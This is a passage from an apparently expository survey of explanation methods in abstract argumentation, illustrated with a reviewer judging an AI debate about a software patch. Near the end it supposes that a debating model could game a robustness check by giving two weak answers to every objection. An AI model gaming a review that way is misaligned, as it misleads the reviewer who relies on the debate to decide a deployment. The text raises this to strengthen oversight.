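The release notes have no path to a, so an explanation should leave them out. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, call an argument relevant to a claim if it attacks or defends the claim, directly or along a longer path, and does not attack itself. Their later article, *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024), gives the intuition that changing the status of a relevant argument may change the status of the claim. The claim's status does not always change. For example, e has a path to a, but a would remain accepted without e because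 h also defeats b.

A defender may also fail to make an argument acceptable. Borg and Bex describe three arguments that attack one another in a circle. Each defends the other two, and also itself if one follows the circle twice, yet no admissible set contains any of them. Relevance therefore only narrows the choice of arguments, and a further condition must ensure that the chosen ones succeed.

### Explanations that can defend themselves

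Fan and Toni proposed such a condition, related admissibility, in *On Computing Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, and developed it in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (2015). A set is related admissible if it is admissible and contains an argument, called its topic, that every member defends. An explanation of a claim is a related admissible set with the claim as its topic. Every argument counts as defending itself, so the claim is always part of its own explanation.

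Any explanation of a must contain g, the only argument that attacks f. It must also contain h or c to attack b, and if it contains c, it must contain e to defend c against d. Four sets meet these conditions: {a, g, h}, {a, e, g, h}, {a, c, e, g} and {a, c, e, g, h}.

Fan and Toni compare explanations by which arguments they contain and by how many. An explanation is compact if removing arguments from it never yields another explanation, and minimal if no other explanation has fewer arguments. It is verbose if no larger explanation contains it, and maximal if no other explanation has more arguments. For the patch, {a, g, h} and {a, c, e, g} are compact, but only {a, g, h} is minimal. The set of all five arguments is both verbose and maximal. In {a, e, g, h}, e is relevant but unnecessary, because the only argument it protects is missing.

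The two compact explanations are the defence sets of the thread tree and the lock tree. Fan and Toni prove that the defence set of any admissible dispute tree is an explanation, but it need not be compact. In their example, someone picks student accommodation in London over two hotels, the John Howard and the Ritz. The John Howard is noisy, the Ritz is fully booked, and neither is cheap. A tree could reject the John Howard for its noise and the Ritz for its price. The noise argument in its defence set would be unnecessary, because price alone rules out both hotels. The minimal explanation is that neither hotel is cheap. The explanation that the John Howard is noisy and the Ritz is fully booked is also compact, because neither reason alone rules out both hotels.

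Sometimes no single verbose explanation can give all the reasons for a claim, because some of them conflict. Suppose a debater also answered b by saying that the other thread now reads its own copy of the data. This contradicts h, the argument that the thread has been removed, so the two answers would attack each other. No explanation could contain both, so there would be two verbose explanations. This could easily happen with LLM debaters, which may offer several incompatible answers to the same objection.

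### Sufficient sets and necessary arguments

In a 2020 paper, Borg and Bex tried to shorten explanations further. They call a set of arguments sufficient for accepting a claim if it is relevant to the claim, is conflict-free, and defends the claim against all its attackers. They call an argument necessary if it is relevant to the claim and belongs to every admissible set that contains the claim.

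Only b and f attack a directly. If "all its attackers" means these two, the minimal sufficient sets are {g, h} and {c, g}. Each contains one argument that attacks f and one that attacks b, and neither includes the claim itself. The set {c, g} is not admissible because it does not defend itself against d.

The 2020 paper is inconsistent on whether such a set should count. One of its examples calls a single argument sufficient although an attack on that argument goes unanswered, which fits the reading just given. But a proposition in the paper states that every sufficient set is admissible, and its proof also counts indirect attackers. On that stricter reading, {c, g} is not sufficient unless e is added. The 2024 article also states that sufficient sets are admissible, and it includes the claim itself in them, so {a, c, g} does not qualify there either. The looser reading is still worth considering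 because it produces a short answer that a person might give, such as "The patch is safe because a lock guards the memory and a load test ran last night."

Necessity is less affected by this problem. Every admissible set that contains a also contains g, since nothing else attacks f. Neither c nor h is necessary, because each can replace the other against b. So g is the only necessary argument besides a, which is another reason for a reviewer to check the load test first.

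Looking only at whole arguments can miss a weakness they share. Suppose the debaters took both c and h from the same commit message, the note a programmer writes to describe a change. Neither argument is necessary, but the message is, because both answers to b fail without it. In the 2024 article, Borg and Bex handle such cases by listing the premises of each sufficient set and keeping those that appear on every list. This could be valuable in AI debate, where two models may rely on one document without either pointing it out. The method requires a record of each argument's premises, which an abstract argument graph does not contain.

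Borg and Bex also define sufficiency for claims that are not accepted, but here a short explanation can be misleading. If g were missing from the patch debate, f would be accepted and a would be rejected. The set {f} is then sufficient for the rejection, but so is {b}, because the definition allows any set of relevant arguments that includes a direct attacker. They describe these as sets that would cause the rejection if accepted, but b is not accepted, since h defeats it. A reviewer told that the patch failed because of the shared memory would investigate a problem that the debate had already settled. An explanation of a rejection should therefore cite only attackers that the semantics accepts. When the claim is undecided, no attacker is accepted, and the explanation should say that the conflict remains open.

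In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025) adapt sufficient and necessary explanations to weighted argument graphs, but use them to explain why an update changed which arguments are stronger than others.

### Strong explanations

Ulbricht and Wallner, in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, test an explanation by removing other parts of the debate. A set of arguments is a strong explanation of a claim if the claim is accepted in every subgraph that contains the set, where a subgraph consists of some of the arguments and all the attacks between them. The set must include the claim and attack each of the claim's direct attackers.

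The set {a, c, g} fails this test. The subgraph with a, b, c, d and g contains it but leaves out e and h. Nothing in that subgraph attacks d, so d defeats c. Nothing is then left to defeat b, so b defeats a. Adding e gives {a, c, e, g}, which passes because e defends c against d. The set {a, g, h} also passes, because nothing attacks g or h. These two sets are the minimal strong explanations of a, meaning that no argument can be dropped from either.

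The table compares all the candidates, leaving out a, which the 2020 definition of sufficiency does not include.

| Arguments besides a | Explanation (Fan and Toni) | Sufficient, counting direct attackers only | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, h | Compact and minimal | Yes, minimal | Yes, minimal |
| c, g | No | Yes, minimal | No |
| c, e, g | Compact | Yes | Yes, minimal |
| e, g, h | Yes | Yes | Yes |
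| c, e, g, h | Verbose and maximal | Yes | Yes |

In the patch debate, compact and minimal strong explanations are the same sets. Ulbricht and Wallner show that they can differ when one argument attacks several others. In their example, a group discusses in 2020 whether to hold a conference online:

- V: the conference should be online, to avoid a superspreader event.
- P: that is not the same as meeting in person. (attacks V)
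- Y: agreed, but not in 2020. (attacks P)
- F: flying to meetings damages the environment. (attacks both P and Y)
- L: such a small community has little effect on the climate. (attacks F)

The only admissible set that contains V is {V, Y, L}, in which Y defeats P and L protects Y from F. But the smaller set {V, Y} is already a strong explanation, because if L is absent, F defeats both Y and P, so V is still accepted. F attacks V along a path of length three and defends it along a path of length two.

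This example also shows that an argument can be necessary for a claim even if removing it would not change the verdict. L is necessary for V by Borg and Bex's definition, because every admissible set that contains V also contains L. Yet if L had never been raised, V would still have been accepted because of F. "Necessary" here means that any defence of the claim must include the argument, given everything else in the debate. In the patch debate, the two tests give the same result for g, but a reviewer should not assume that they always do.

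A minimal strong explanation can even contain arguments that attack each other, because different members may secure the claim's acceptance in different subgraphs. It therefore makes more sense as a list of things to check than as a list of reasons. With {a, g, h}, a reviewer who has confirmed the load test and the removal of the thread can delete any other arguments she finds false, and the claim will still be accepted. The guarantee doesn't cover new arguments, because every subgraph contains only arguments the debaters raised. Ulbricht and Wallner extend the approach towards arguments with internal structure in *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks*.

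### Short explanations and answered challenges

The sets {g, h} and {c, g} are the same size, so a system that looks for the fewest arguments could return either one. Nothing in the debate attacks g or h. However, d attacks c and e defends c against d, and a reviewer shown only {c, g} would see neither d nor e.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such exchanges out. Borg and Bex argue that people usually prefer simpler explanations. In an example based on a system used by the Netherlands Police, they use necessity and sufficiency to reduce explanations to the core reasons. Thimm points out that the size of an extension can distract from the reasons a particular argument is acceptable. A short set can also be defended as a conditional answer. If c and g are accepted, a must be too, and anyone who wonders about c can ask a second question. In a debate with hundreds of arguments, an explanation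 that recorded every answered challenge would be close to the full transcript.

For a reviewer who has to approve a deployment, the case against omitting the challenge to c seems stronger, because she would have to know there was something to ask about. Without the challenge, she may not realize that the lock might be released too early, which is the most useful point the opposing debater contributed. Even if she already suspects this, she can't tell from {c, g} whether the debaters considered it. The omitted answer may also be the weakest step in the argument. On this route, the patch is safe only if the log really is from an old version, which a reviewer could probably check in a few minutes.

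A compact explanation is a better default than a minimal sufficient set, because it must include a reply to every challenge to its own members. But it lists only the defenders. "The log is from an old version" makes little sense as a reason to deploy a patch unless the reader also sees d, the objection it answers. So an explanation should pair each defender with the attack it meets: h answers b, g answers f, and nothing attacks h or g. This amounts to writing the thread tree as a sentence. When the only defence is long, a system could show the direct replies first and mark those that someone challenged, so the reviewer can open the rest.

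### Explanations as ordered steps

A set of arguments doesn't show the order of the reasoning, which matters when one argument can be accepted only after another. Thimm restores this order using initial sets, which are minimal non-empty admissible sets. Each initial set either settles a single conflict or consists of one unattacked argument.

The construction starts by choosing an initial set and accepting its members. It then removes them from the graph, together with everything they attack, and repeats both steps on what remains. Thimm proves that this procedure can build every non-empty admissible set and that it produces only admissible sets. The resulting list of initial sets is called a serialisation sequence.

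The patch debate starts with three initial sets, {e}, {g} and {h}. Choosing {g} removes g and f, and then choosing {h} removes h and b. Nothing now attacks a, so {a} becomes an initial set, and the sequence is ({g}, {h}, {a}). The lock route gives ({e}, {c}, {g}, {a}), among other sequences. Here c can't come first, because d attacks it until choosing {e} removes d.

Lars Bengel, in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), suggests that such sequences can show the order in which someone must present arguments for them to be accepted together. However, only part of the order is fixed. On the lock route, e must come before c and c before a, but g can come anywhere before a. A system that shows one sequence should avoid implying that every step depends on the one before.

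Sequences also show where a verdict depends on a choice. Thimm distinguishes three types of initial set, and g can belong to any of them, depending on how the system draws the graph. The second and third rows use the variants from the discussion of dispute trees.

| Type | Condition | When {g} is of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | No argument attacks it | In the original debate |
| Unchallenged | Some argument attacks it, but no initial set does | f and g attack each other, but both reports about the release checklist undermine f |
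| Challenged | Another initial set attacks it | f and g attack each other, and nothing else attacks f |

In the third case, {f} is also an initial set, and accepting g means choosing it over f. A sequence could mark that step as a choice and the acceptance of h as forced, a distinction that the finished set of accepted arguments would not show. *Choices and their Consequences* (Baumann and Ulbricht, 2021) similarly separates the choices behind an accepted set from the steps that follow deterministically. The grounded semantics avoids such choices, so a is undecided in the third case.

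### The cost of finding small explanations

How hard it is to find a small explanation depends on what "small" means. Ulbricht and Wallner show that a program can check in polynomial time whether an admissible set containing the claim is minimal, meaning that no smaller admissible subset contains the claim. For each argument in the set, the program starts from the full set, removes that argument, then repeatedly drops any argument that the remaining ones no longer defend. If the claim survives any of these tests, the set is not minimal.

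Removing e from {a, e, g, h} leaves {a, g, h}, in which every argument is still defended, so e was not needed. Removing g from {a, g, h} would leave a undefended against f, and removing h would leave a undefended against b, so {a, g, h} is compact. A program can find a compact explanation of any claim in the grounded extension by starting with the whole extension and removing unneeded arguments in this way.

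Finding the explanation with the fewest arguments is harder. Suppose the claim has many attackers and each possible reply answers several of them, as the price argument did for the two hotels. Choosing the fewest replies that together answer every attack is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in polynomial time. This difficulty can arise even in a debate without loops, but it may not matter much for debates of a few dozen arguments.

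Checking a strong explanation is also hard in general, because the number of subgraphs doubles with every argument outside the set. For {a, c, g} there are five such arguments and so 32 subgraphs, and the explanation fails if the claim is unacceptable in even one of them. Ulbricht and Wallner prove that the check is coNP-complete under grounded semantics. Roughly, this means that a subgraph that refutes the explanation is easy to verify once found, but there is no known fast way to establish that none exists. The check is harder still under preferred semantics, because deciding whether the claim is acceptable can be difficult even within one subgraph. Confirming that a strong explanation is also minimal takes more computation under both semantics.

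If the claim is in the grounded extension, the whole extension is a strong explanation, though not necessarily a minimal one, and a program can compute it in polynomial time. In a debate without loops, trimming the extension to a compact explanation keeps it strong. The trimmed set may still contain an argument that a minimal strong explanation could omit, such as L in the conference debate, but it will include an answer to every challenge that the debaters raised against its members.

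## Which attacks would change the verdict if they were removed

A system can explain why a claim was accepted by showing one successful defence. It can fully explain a rejection only by proving that every possible defence fails. Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020) point out in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* that such a proof can be exponentially large without giving an informative reason.

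A system can explain why a claim is rejected under the grounded semantics by naming an accepted attacker and showing that attacker's dispute tree. But this doesn't tell the losing side what it would have to change, and it is impossible for an undecided claim, which has no accepted attacker. Researchers have therefore developed explanations that show what would have to be removed from the graph to change the verdict.

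### Explaining a rejection by what would undo it

Fan and Toni, in *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, define two kinds of explanation for why a claim is not acceptable, meaning that it belongs to no admissible set. The first is a minimal set of arguments whose removal would make the claim acceptable. The second is a minimal set of attacks whose removal would do the same while all the arguments stay. A set is minimal if removing only part of it would not be enough.

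Suppose the patch debate had ended before anyone raised e, g or h. Then no argument attacks f, the objection about the missing load test. The early release of the lock, d, defeats c, so b also stands. Removing b and f would make the claim, a, acceptable, and so would removing d and f, because c would then defeat b. Expressed as attacks, the explanations are {b→a, f→a} and {d→c, f→a}.

It is not obvious whether the explanation should cite b or d. One could call d the root cause, since b already has a reply that only d defeats. One could equally cite b, since the lock would not matter if the memory were not shared. Fan and Toni consider a similar case and conclude that the choice may depend on the application. For the patch, it probably depends on whether the team would find it easier to release the lock later or stop sharing the memory.

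Borg and Bex call an argument necessary for a rejection if the claim would be accepted without it. No argument is necessary here, because b and f each defeat a. Removing one argument at a time would therefore not identify any reason for the rejection, even though the patch has two serious problems.

Removing arguments and removing attacks can give different results. Suppose the only objections to the claim that a patch is safe are that its new timeout is too short and that it is too long. These contradict each other, so they attack each other as well as the claim. Removing arguments requires removing both, since either one alone would defeat the claim. But removing a single attack is enough. If a short timeout no longer counted against the patch, someone could consistently hold that the timeout is too short and the patch is safe, using the first point to answer the objection that the timeout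 is too long. Fan and Toni describe this as allying the claim with one of its opponents. It works only because they ask for admissibility. Under the grounded semantics, both objections and the claim would remain undecided, so a second attack would have to be removed.

Removing an argument is sometimes a smaller change than removing attacks. For example, the objection that the server's clock was wrong attacks both e and g. If nobody has checked the clock and h is missing, this objection causes both b and f to be accepted. Deleting the objection would restore the claim, whereas doing so by deleting only attacks would take two deletions.

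Fan and Toni recommend explanations in terms of arguments to anyone who wants to change the verdict, because adding a successful attack on every argument in the set has the same effect on the claim as removing those arguments. Explanations in terms of attacks don't have this property. In the timeout example, refuting only the complaint that the timeout is too long would leave the opposite complaint standing, and the claim would fail.

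Both kinds of explanation can be found by pruning dispute trees, which means deleting a node and everything below it until the tree becomes admissible. However, an explanation from a single tree can include more than necessary. Suppose an objection has two possible replies, and one counter-argument attacks both of them while another attacks only the first. Removing the shared counter-argument is enough, because the second reply then succeeds. Pruning only the tree with the first reply would remove both counter-arguments. Finding a minimal explanation therefore requires examining all the trees, and Fan and Toni suggest using just one when that takes too much computation. They did not test any of these explanations with users.

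### Parts of a debate that rule out acceptance

A list of things to remove shows how to change a verdict but does not quite give a reason for it. Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran (2020), in *Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation*, proposed an explanation that comes closer. As Niskanen and Järvisalo restate it, a set of arguments explains a rejection if the claim remains unacceptable in every subgraph that contains the set, so adding back any of the other arguments in the debate cannot make the claim acceptable. This is the counterpart, for rejected claims, of Ulbricht and Wallner's strong explanations.

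In the patch debate without e, g and h, there are two minimal sets of this kind. One is {f}, because nothing in the debate attacks f. The other is {b, d}. The set {b} is not enough because adding c would defeat b, but c cannot help when d is present. A reviewer would learn that the patch failed for two independent reasons: it was never tested under load, and it shares memory behind a lock that is released too early.

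Niskanen and Järvisalo use the term "diagnosis" for a set whose removal makes the claim acceptable, and note that Fan and Toni's explanations are minimal diagnoses. Every diagnosis shares at least one argument with every rejecting set, because a repair has to break every reason for the rejection. For example, the diagnoses {b, f} and {d, f} each contain one argument from the rejecting set {f} and one from the rejecting set {b, d}. If a diagnosis had no argument in common with some rejecting set, removing the diagnosis would make the claim acceptable while leaving that rejecting set whole, which contradicts the definition of a rejecting set.

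Small reasons (rejecting sets) are harder to find than small repairs (diagnoses). A program can check a proposed repair by removing its arguments and looking for one admissible set that contains the claim, but to check a proposed reason it must rule out every way of adding the other arguments back. Deciding whether there is a diagnosis of at most a given size is NP-complete, while the same question for rejecting sets is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

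Niskanen and Järvisalo also tested their method on 211 rejected claims from the benchmarks of a 2019 solver competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It found a smallest rejecting set for more than 80% of them. The earlier method of Saribatur and colleagues solved about 40% when the sets consisted of arguments and about 20% when they consisted of attacks. Some of the smallest sets had over 4,000 elements, too many for a reviewer to use, but all those with more than 50 came from one family of artificial graphs. The benchmarks are meant for testing solvers and are not records of debates, so it is unclear how large the sets would be for a real debate.

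### What would overturn the verdict on the patch

The same approach works for an accepted claim if one looks for removals that would make it fail. In the full patch debate under the grounded semantics, the results are:

| Attacks removed | Effect | Verdict on a |
|---|---|---|
| g→f | Nothing answers f | Rejected |
| h→b | c still defeats b | Accepted |
| c→b | h still defeats b | Accepted |
| e→d | d defeats c, but h still defeats b | Accepted |
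| c→b and h→b | Nothing answers b | Rejected |
| e→d and h→b | d defeats c, so b stands | Rejected |

The remaining attacks, b→a, f→a and d→c, all count against the claim, so removing them cannot help overturn the verdict. The minimal overturning sets are therefore {g→f}, {c→b, h→b} and {e→d, h→b}.

Removing an attack represents finding that a reply does not answer its objection. If last night's load test ran on a different build, g may still be true, but g→f fails and the verdict reverses. If the team removed the other thread but added a new one that reads the same memory, h→b fails. This may also be a good objection, but it doesn't change the verdict by itself because of the lock.

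The overturning sets follow from the two compact explanations of acceptance, {a, g, h} and {a, c, e, g}, because a challenge has to break both of these defences to overturn the verdict. Both rely on g, so a challenge to g→f is enough. Otherwise the challenge has to defeat h in one defence and either c or e in the other. Arguments and attacks correspond exactly here because every argument other than the claim attacks only one other argument.

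Under the grounded semantics, a program can test single attacks by removing each in turn and recomputing the verdict. In a debate with 100 attacks, that takes 100 fast computations. Testing every pair takes another 4,950, and testing larger sets takes even more. A system could reasonably report every single attack and pair whose removal overturns the verdict, and state that it did not test larger sets. In a weighted graph, removing an attack may only change the claim's strength, so the system needs a graded measure of influence.

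### Changing the outcome without changing the graph

In everyday speech, a counterfactual has the form "if this had been different, the outcome would have been different", and a semifactual has the form "even if this had been different, the outcome would have been the same". The table above contains both. If the load-test argument had not attacked f, the patch would have failed. Even if the thread-removal argument had not attacked b, the patch would still have passed.

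Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, use the terms differently. They keep the graph fixed and compare its labellings under a given semantics. The distance between two labellings is the number of arguments whose status differs. For a given labelling and a chosen argument, a counterfactual is the closest labelling in which that argument has a different status. A semifactual is the farthest labelling in which the argument keeps its status.

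In their example, a chef serves either fish or meat, and either white or red wine, but never white wine with meat. That leaves three menus: fish with white, fish with red, and meat with red. A vegetarian who is offered meat with red wants the closest menu without meat. This is fish with red, which changes the status of two items, whereas fish with white would change all four. Another customer has enjoyed meat with red and wants to keep the wine but otherwise have as different a meal as possible. The answer is again fish with red, this time as a semifactual.

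Grounded semantics always gives exactly one labelling, so it has no counterfactuals in this sense. The original patch debate has none under preferred semantics either, because it contains no loops. The version where f and g attack each other has two preferred labellings. One accepts g and a, and the other accepts f and rejects g and a. Each is the counterfactual of the other with respect to a, at a distance of three.

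For a semifactual, suppose that f does not attack g, but a debater answers b by saying that the other thread now reads its own copy of the data, which conflicts with h. One preferred labelling accepts h, the other accepts the new reply, and both accept a. Relative to the first labelling, the second is the semifactual for a, showing that the patch is safe even if the thread is still there and reads its own copy. This helps a reviewer who can't tell which of two incompatible answers is right but only needs one of them to be.

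Counting changed labels can produce ties. Under complete semantics, which also allows labellings that leave a conflict open, the debate where f and g attack each other has a third labelling, with f, g and a all undecided. This labelling and the rejecting one each differ from the accepting one in three labels. Alfano and colleagues allow other distances, including one that counts a change between accepted and rejected as two and a change to or from undecided as one. The undecided labelling is then at distance three and the rejecting one at six. The reviewer would learn that the nearest alternative to "safe" is "unresolved", which seems right when two debaters contradict each other about whether a test took place.

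These questions are generally harder than asking whether a claim is accepted. Under complete semantics, a program can quickly check whether a proposed labelling obeys the rules. Checking that it is the closest one with a different verdict means ruling out all the closer ones, which Alfano and colleagues prove is coNP-complete. Under preferred semantics, deciding whether some extension contains the claim is NP-complete, but deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The program must search for candidates and, for each one it finds, run a second hard search to confirm that no larger admissible set contains the accepted arguments. The bounds for semifactuals are the same. A reviewer's "what if?" could therefore take much longer to answer than the original question, though these are worst cases. The paper gives an algorithm that uses existing solvers but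 reports no running times.

A reviewer of an AI debate usually doubts a particular reply and wants to know what follows if it fails, so changing the graph is the more natural counterfactual for her. Choosing another labelling makes sense only when the debate leaves more than one possible. Alfano and colleagues trace counterfactual reasoning that changes the graph to Sakama, who in 2014 studied statements such as "if a were rejected, then b would be accepted". Researchers in a related area, called enforcement, look for changes to a graph that guarantee a chosen result.

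### Why this claim and not that one

People who ask why a claim was accepted often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) calls the accepted claim the fact and the alternative the foil. The explanation consists of the arguments in the extension that defend the fact and also attack the foil, directly or along a longer path, provided the extension does not defend the foil against them.

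The paper adapts an example from a Netherlands Police system that helps identify fraudulent webshops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and a suspicious web address then counts as evidence of fraud. Exceptions apply if someone retracts the complaint or if the address is registered at the chamber of commerce. Neither exception holds in this case, because the owner is known to the police, which blocks the retraction, and the registration was recently withdrawn. If asked why the shop is fraudulent rather than exempt because of the retraction, the system would mention only the argument that the complaint cannot be retracted, since the registration is irrelevant to that question.

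For the patch, the foil can be either of the direct objections:

| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Why is the patch safe, rather than untested under load (f)? | g |
| Why is the patch safe, rather than in conflict over shared memory (b)? | c, e, h |
| Why is the patch safe, rather than either of these? | c, e, g, h |

The first answer is what a reviewer worried about testing needs. The second is less helpful because it combines two defences without indicating that either would be enough. A contrast restricts the answer to one topic but does not reduce it to a minimal defence, so a system could usefully apply a contrast and a search for minimal defences together.

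A reviewer might not state a foil. Borg and Bex argue that no single rule can supply one, because the natural alternative to granting a loan is refusing it, but a medical diagnosis can have several alternatives. They suggest using all the claim's direct attackers by default. For both the patch and the webshop, this default returns the whole list of defenders, so the contrast doesn't narrow it. It would be better to ask the reviewer which objection worries her.

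The fact and foil must also be incompatible, and one must attack the other at least indirectly. "Why is the patch safe rather than fast?" has no contrastive answer if no argument connects safety with speed. When the two explanations have nothing in common, the method returns both as a pair, which is no more informative than asking two separate questions.

### Drawing the debate in layers

*AF-XRAY* (Xia and Bowers, 2025) presents a tool that combines several of these ideas in one picture. Users load an argument graph, and the tool colours each argument by its status and arranges the arguments in layers according to their length. To define length, the tool treats the computation as a game between a defender and an attacker of an argument. The argument's length is the number of rounds needed to settle its status when the winner plays as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as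 possible.

| Layer | Arguments | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | e, g, h | Nothing attacks them |
| 1 | b, d, f | An argument in layer 0 defeats each one |
| 2 | a, c | All their attackers are in layer 1 |

An undecided argument has no finite length, so it appears outside the layers. The arguments that settle any other argument's status are all in lower layers, so a reader can follow the reasoning upwards from the arguments nobody disputed.

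The tool also classifies attacks. A successful attack is primary if it helps settle the status of its target at the earliest point, and secondary if it comes after other arguments have defeated the target. The attack h→b is primary. The attack c→b is secondary, because c is in layer 2 and h had already defeated b. Xia and Bowers call an attack a "blunder" if it is irrelevant to any argument's status, such as an attack by one rejected argument on another. The patch debate has none. A minimal explanation leaves out secondary attacks and blunders, so the tool draws them less prominently.

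This classification doesn't identify decisive attacks. Both g→f and h→b are primary and look the same, but only removing g→f would change the verdict by itself. Removing h→b would leave the verdict the same because the less prominent c→b would still defeat b. That attack would then become primary, and the claim would move from layer 2 to layer 4, so the verdict would rest on a longer chain of replies. Secondary attacks therefore deserve as much attention as primary ones when judging how robust a verdict is.

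For undecided graphs, AF-XRAY does search for attacks to remove. The user picks one of the ways to resolve the conflict, and the program finds the critical attack sets for it. These are minimal sets of attacks that, when temporarily suspended, give a grounded labelling with nothing undecided and the chosen outcome. When f and g attack each other, there are two resolutions:

| Attack suspended | Accepted | Verdict on the patch |
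|---|---|---|
| f→g | a, c, e, g, h | Accepted |
| g→f | c, e, f, h | Rejected |

Suspending f→a would also make the claim acceptable, but f and g would remain undecided, so {f→a} is not a critical set. Fan and Toni's method does not help here. Although the grounded verdict is undecided, a already belongs to an admissible set, so by their definition there is no failure to explain.

Xia and Bowers demonstrate the tool on legal cases about the ownership of wild animals. In *Pierson v. Post*, one side argued that pursuing an animal is not enough to own it, and the other that physically seizing it is not necessary. These two arguments attack each other, which leaves them and three others undecided. Suspending either attack settles all five. Xia and Bowers connect the choice of which attack to suspend to the social values a court puts first.

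Whether last night's load test took place, by contrast, is a question of fact. Suspending f→g means assuming that it did, and the reviewer should do that only after seeing the test log. AF-XRAY can identify the assumption but gives no reason to make it. A graph may also have too many resolutions to browse. Ten separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments would produce 1,024.

The only evidence for the tool is the demonstration. Xia and Bowers want non-experts in argumentation to be able to find the source of an ambiguity, but they report no user study. They also give no benchmark to support their claim that the tool provides deeper analysis than any comparable system they know of.

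### Where a challenge matters and where an error is likely

If all the replies are about equally likely to be wrong, it makes sense for a reviewer with little time to check the decisive attacks first. For the patch, that means checking the load test. But the graph contains no information about how likely each reply is to be wrong.

Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that the load test fails to answer f at only 2%, because an automated system recorded the build and the result. She is much less sure about the shared memory, and puts the chance that the removal of the thread fails to answer b at 30% and the chance that the lock defence fails at 40%. If these failures are independent, b has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% chance of surviving, six times that of f. The most likely way for the verdict to be wrong therefore involves two failures, neither of which is decisive alone. If c and h both came from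 the same mistaken commit message, the failures would not be independent, and b's chance of surviving could be as high as 30%.

A list of overturning sets is therefore more useful than a list of single decisive attacks. The reviewer can also use it to decide what to do after each check. If she finds that h does not answer b, the verdict still stands, but c→b and e→d both become decisive, so she should check the lock next. If she is certain that h answers b, she can ignore the dispute about the lock.

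Debaters could exploit a rule that directs attention only to attacks that are decisive on their own. A model arguing for the patch could give two weak answers to every objection, so that removing any single attack would leave the verdict unchanged. The case would look robust even if all the answers were wrong.

Removing attacks also doesn't show the effect of objections that nobody raised. In the patch debate, one new unanswered objection to a or g would overturn the verdict, but one to h would not. A system can compute where a new objection would overturn the verdict, but someone still has to think of the objection.

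## How much each attack counts in a weighted debate

Removing an attack may leave the verdict unchanged under the grounded semantics, but in a weighted argument graph most removals change the claim's strength at least slightly, so a reviewer can ask how much each attack matters. Researchers have proposed several measures of this influence. These measures can give different sizes for the same influence, and they sometimes differ on whether an argument helps or harms the claim.

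### The patch debate with scores

Suppose that a, the claim that the patch is safe, has a base score of 0.7, every other argument has a base score of 0.8, and the patch passes if a's strength is at least 0.5. Because this debate contains no supports, DF-QuAD computes an argument's strength by multiplying its base score by (1 − s) for each of its attackers, where s is that attacker's strength.

| Argument | Calculation | Strength |
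|---|---|---|
| e, g, h | No attackers | 0.8 |
| d (the lock is released too early) | 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.16 |
| f (no test under load) | 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.16 |
| c (a lock guards the memory) | 0.8 × (1 − 0.16) | 0.672 |
| b (another thread reads the memory) | 0.8 × (1 − 0.672) × (1 − 0.8) | 0.052 |
| a (the patch is safe) | 0.7 × (1 − 0.052) × (1 − 0.16) | 0.557 |

The patch passes, but removing one of the defending attacks can now overturn the verdict in cases where it would not have done so under the grounded semantics.

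| Attack removed | Strength of a | Weighted verdict | Grounded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| g→f | 0.133 | Fails | Rejected |
| h→b | 0.434 | Fails | Accepted |
| c→b | 0.494 | Fails | Accepted |
| e→d | 0.509 | Passes | Accepted |

Under the grounded semantics, h (the other thread was removed) defeats b completely, so the patch is defended even without the lock. Under DF-QuAD, h reduces b's strength by four fifths, and c (the lock) reduces what remains by about two thirds. The patch's strength stays above 0.5 only if both attacks on b are present.

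Which treatment is better depends on what the scores mean. In a debate like this one, with no supports and each argument attacking only one other, the scores can be read as probabilities. Suppose each argument is sound with a probability equal to its base score, independently of the others. Then a's strength is the probability that the grounded semantics would accept a once the unsound arguments were deleted. On this reading the two semantics don't conflict, because the grounded semantics assumes every argument is sound, while DF-QuAD allows for the chance that both replies to b are unsound. The threshold also looks far too low, since few teams would deploy a patch with a 56% chance of being safe.

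As in the library example, the verdict also depends heavily on the base scores. If the seven other arguments had base scores of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the strength of a would be 0.627, and g→f would again be the only attack whose removal overturns the verdict. An LLM estimating base scores probably could not reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.9.

Changing the gradual semantics can matter just as much. The quadratic energy semantics adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers and, if the total is x, divides the base score by 1 + x². With the original scores, argument a gets a strength of 0.449, so the patch fails before anyone has challenged anything. A team should therefore choose the semantics and the threshold before it sees the debate. The reviewer should also know if a verdict holds under one reasonable choice but not another.

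### Removal, Shapley values and gradients

The simplest measure of an attack r is the change in the claim's strength when r is removed:

Removal(r) = σ(a) − σ₋ᵣ(a)

Here σ(a) is the claim's strength in the full graph, and σ₋ᵣ(a) is its strength without the attack r. A positive score means the attack helps the claim. For g→f, the score is 0.557 − 0.133 = 0.424.

Scoring attacks separately is useful when an argument makes more than one. For example, the objection that the server's clock was wrong attacks both e and g. With a base score of 0.8, it lowers the score of a from 0.557 to 0.203. Removing only its attack on g would raise a to 0.519, while removing only its attack on e would raise it to 0.218. A reviewer who doubts the objection should therefore first check whether the clock affected the date of the load test, and can leave the log for later.

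The second measure comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic (2017), in *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value*, applied it to the direct attacks on an argument. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments’ Strength*, extended it to all the attacks and supports in a graph, including indirect ones. One starts with the arguments alone, adds the attacks and supports one at a time in random order, and records how much the claim's strength changes when r arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

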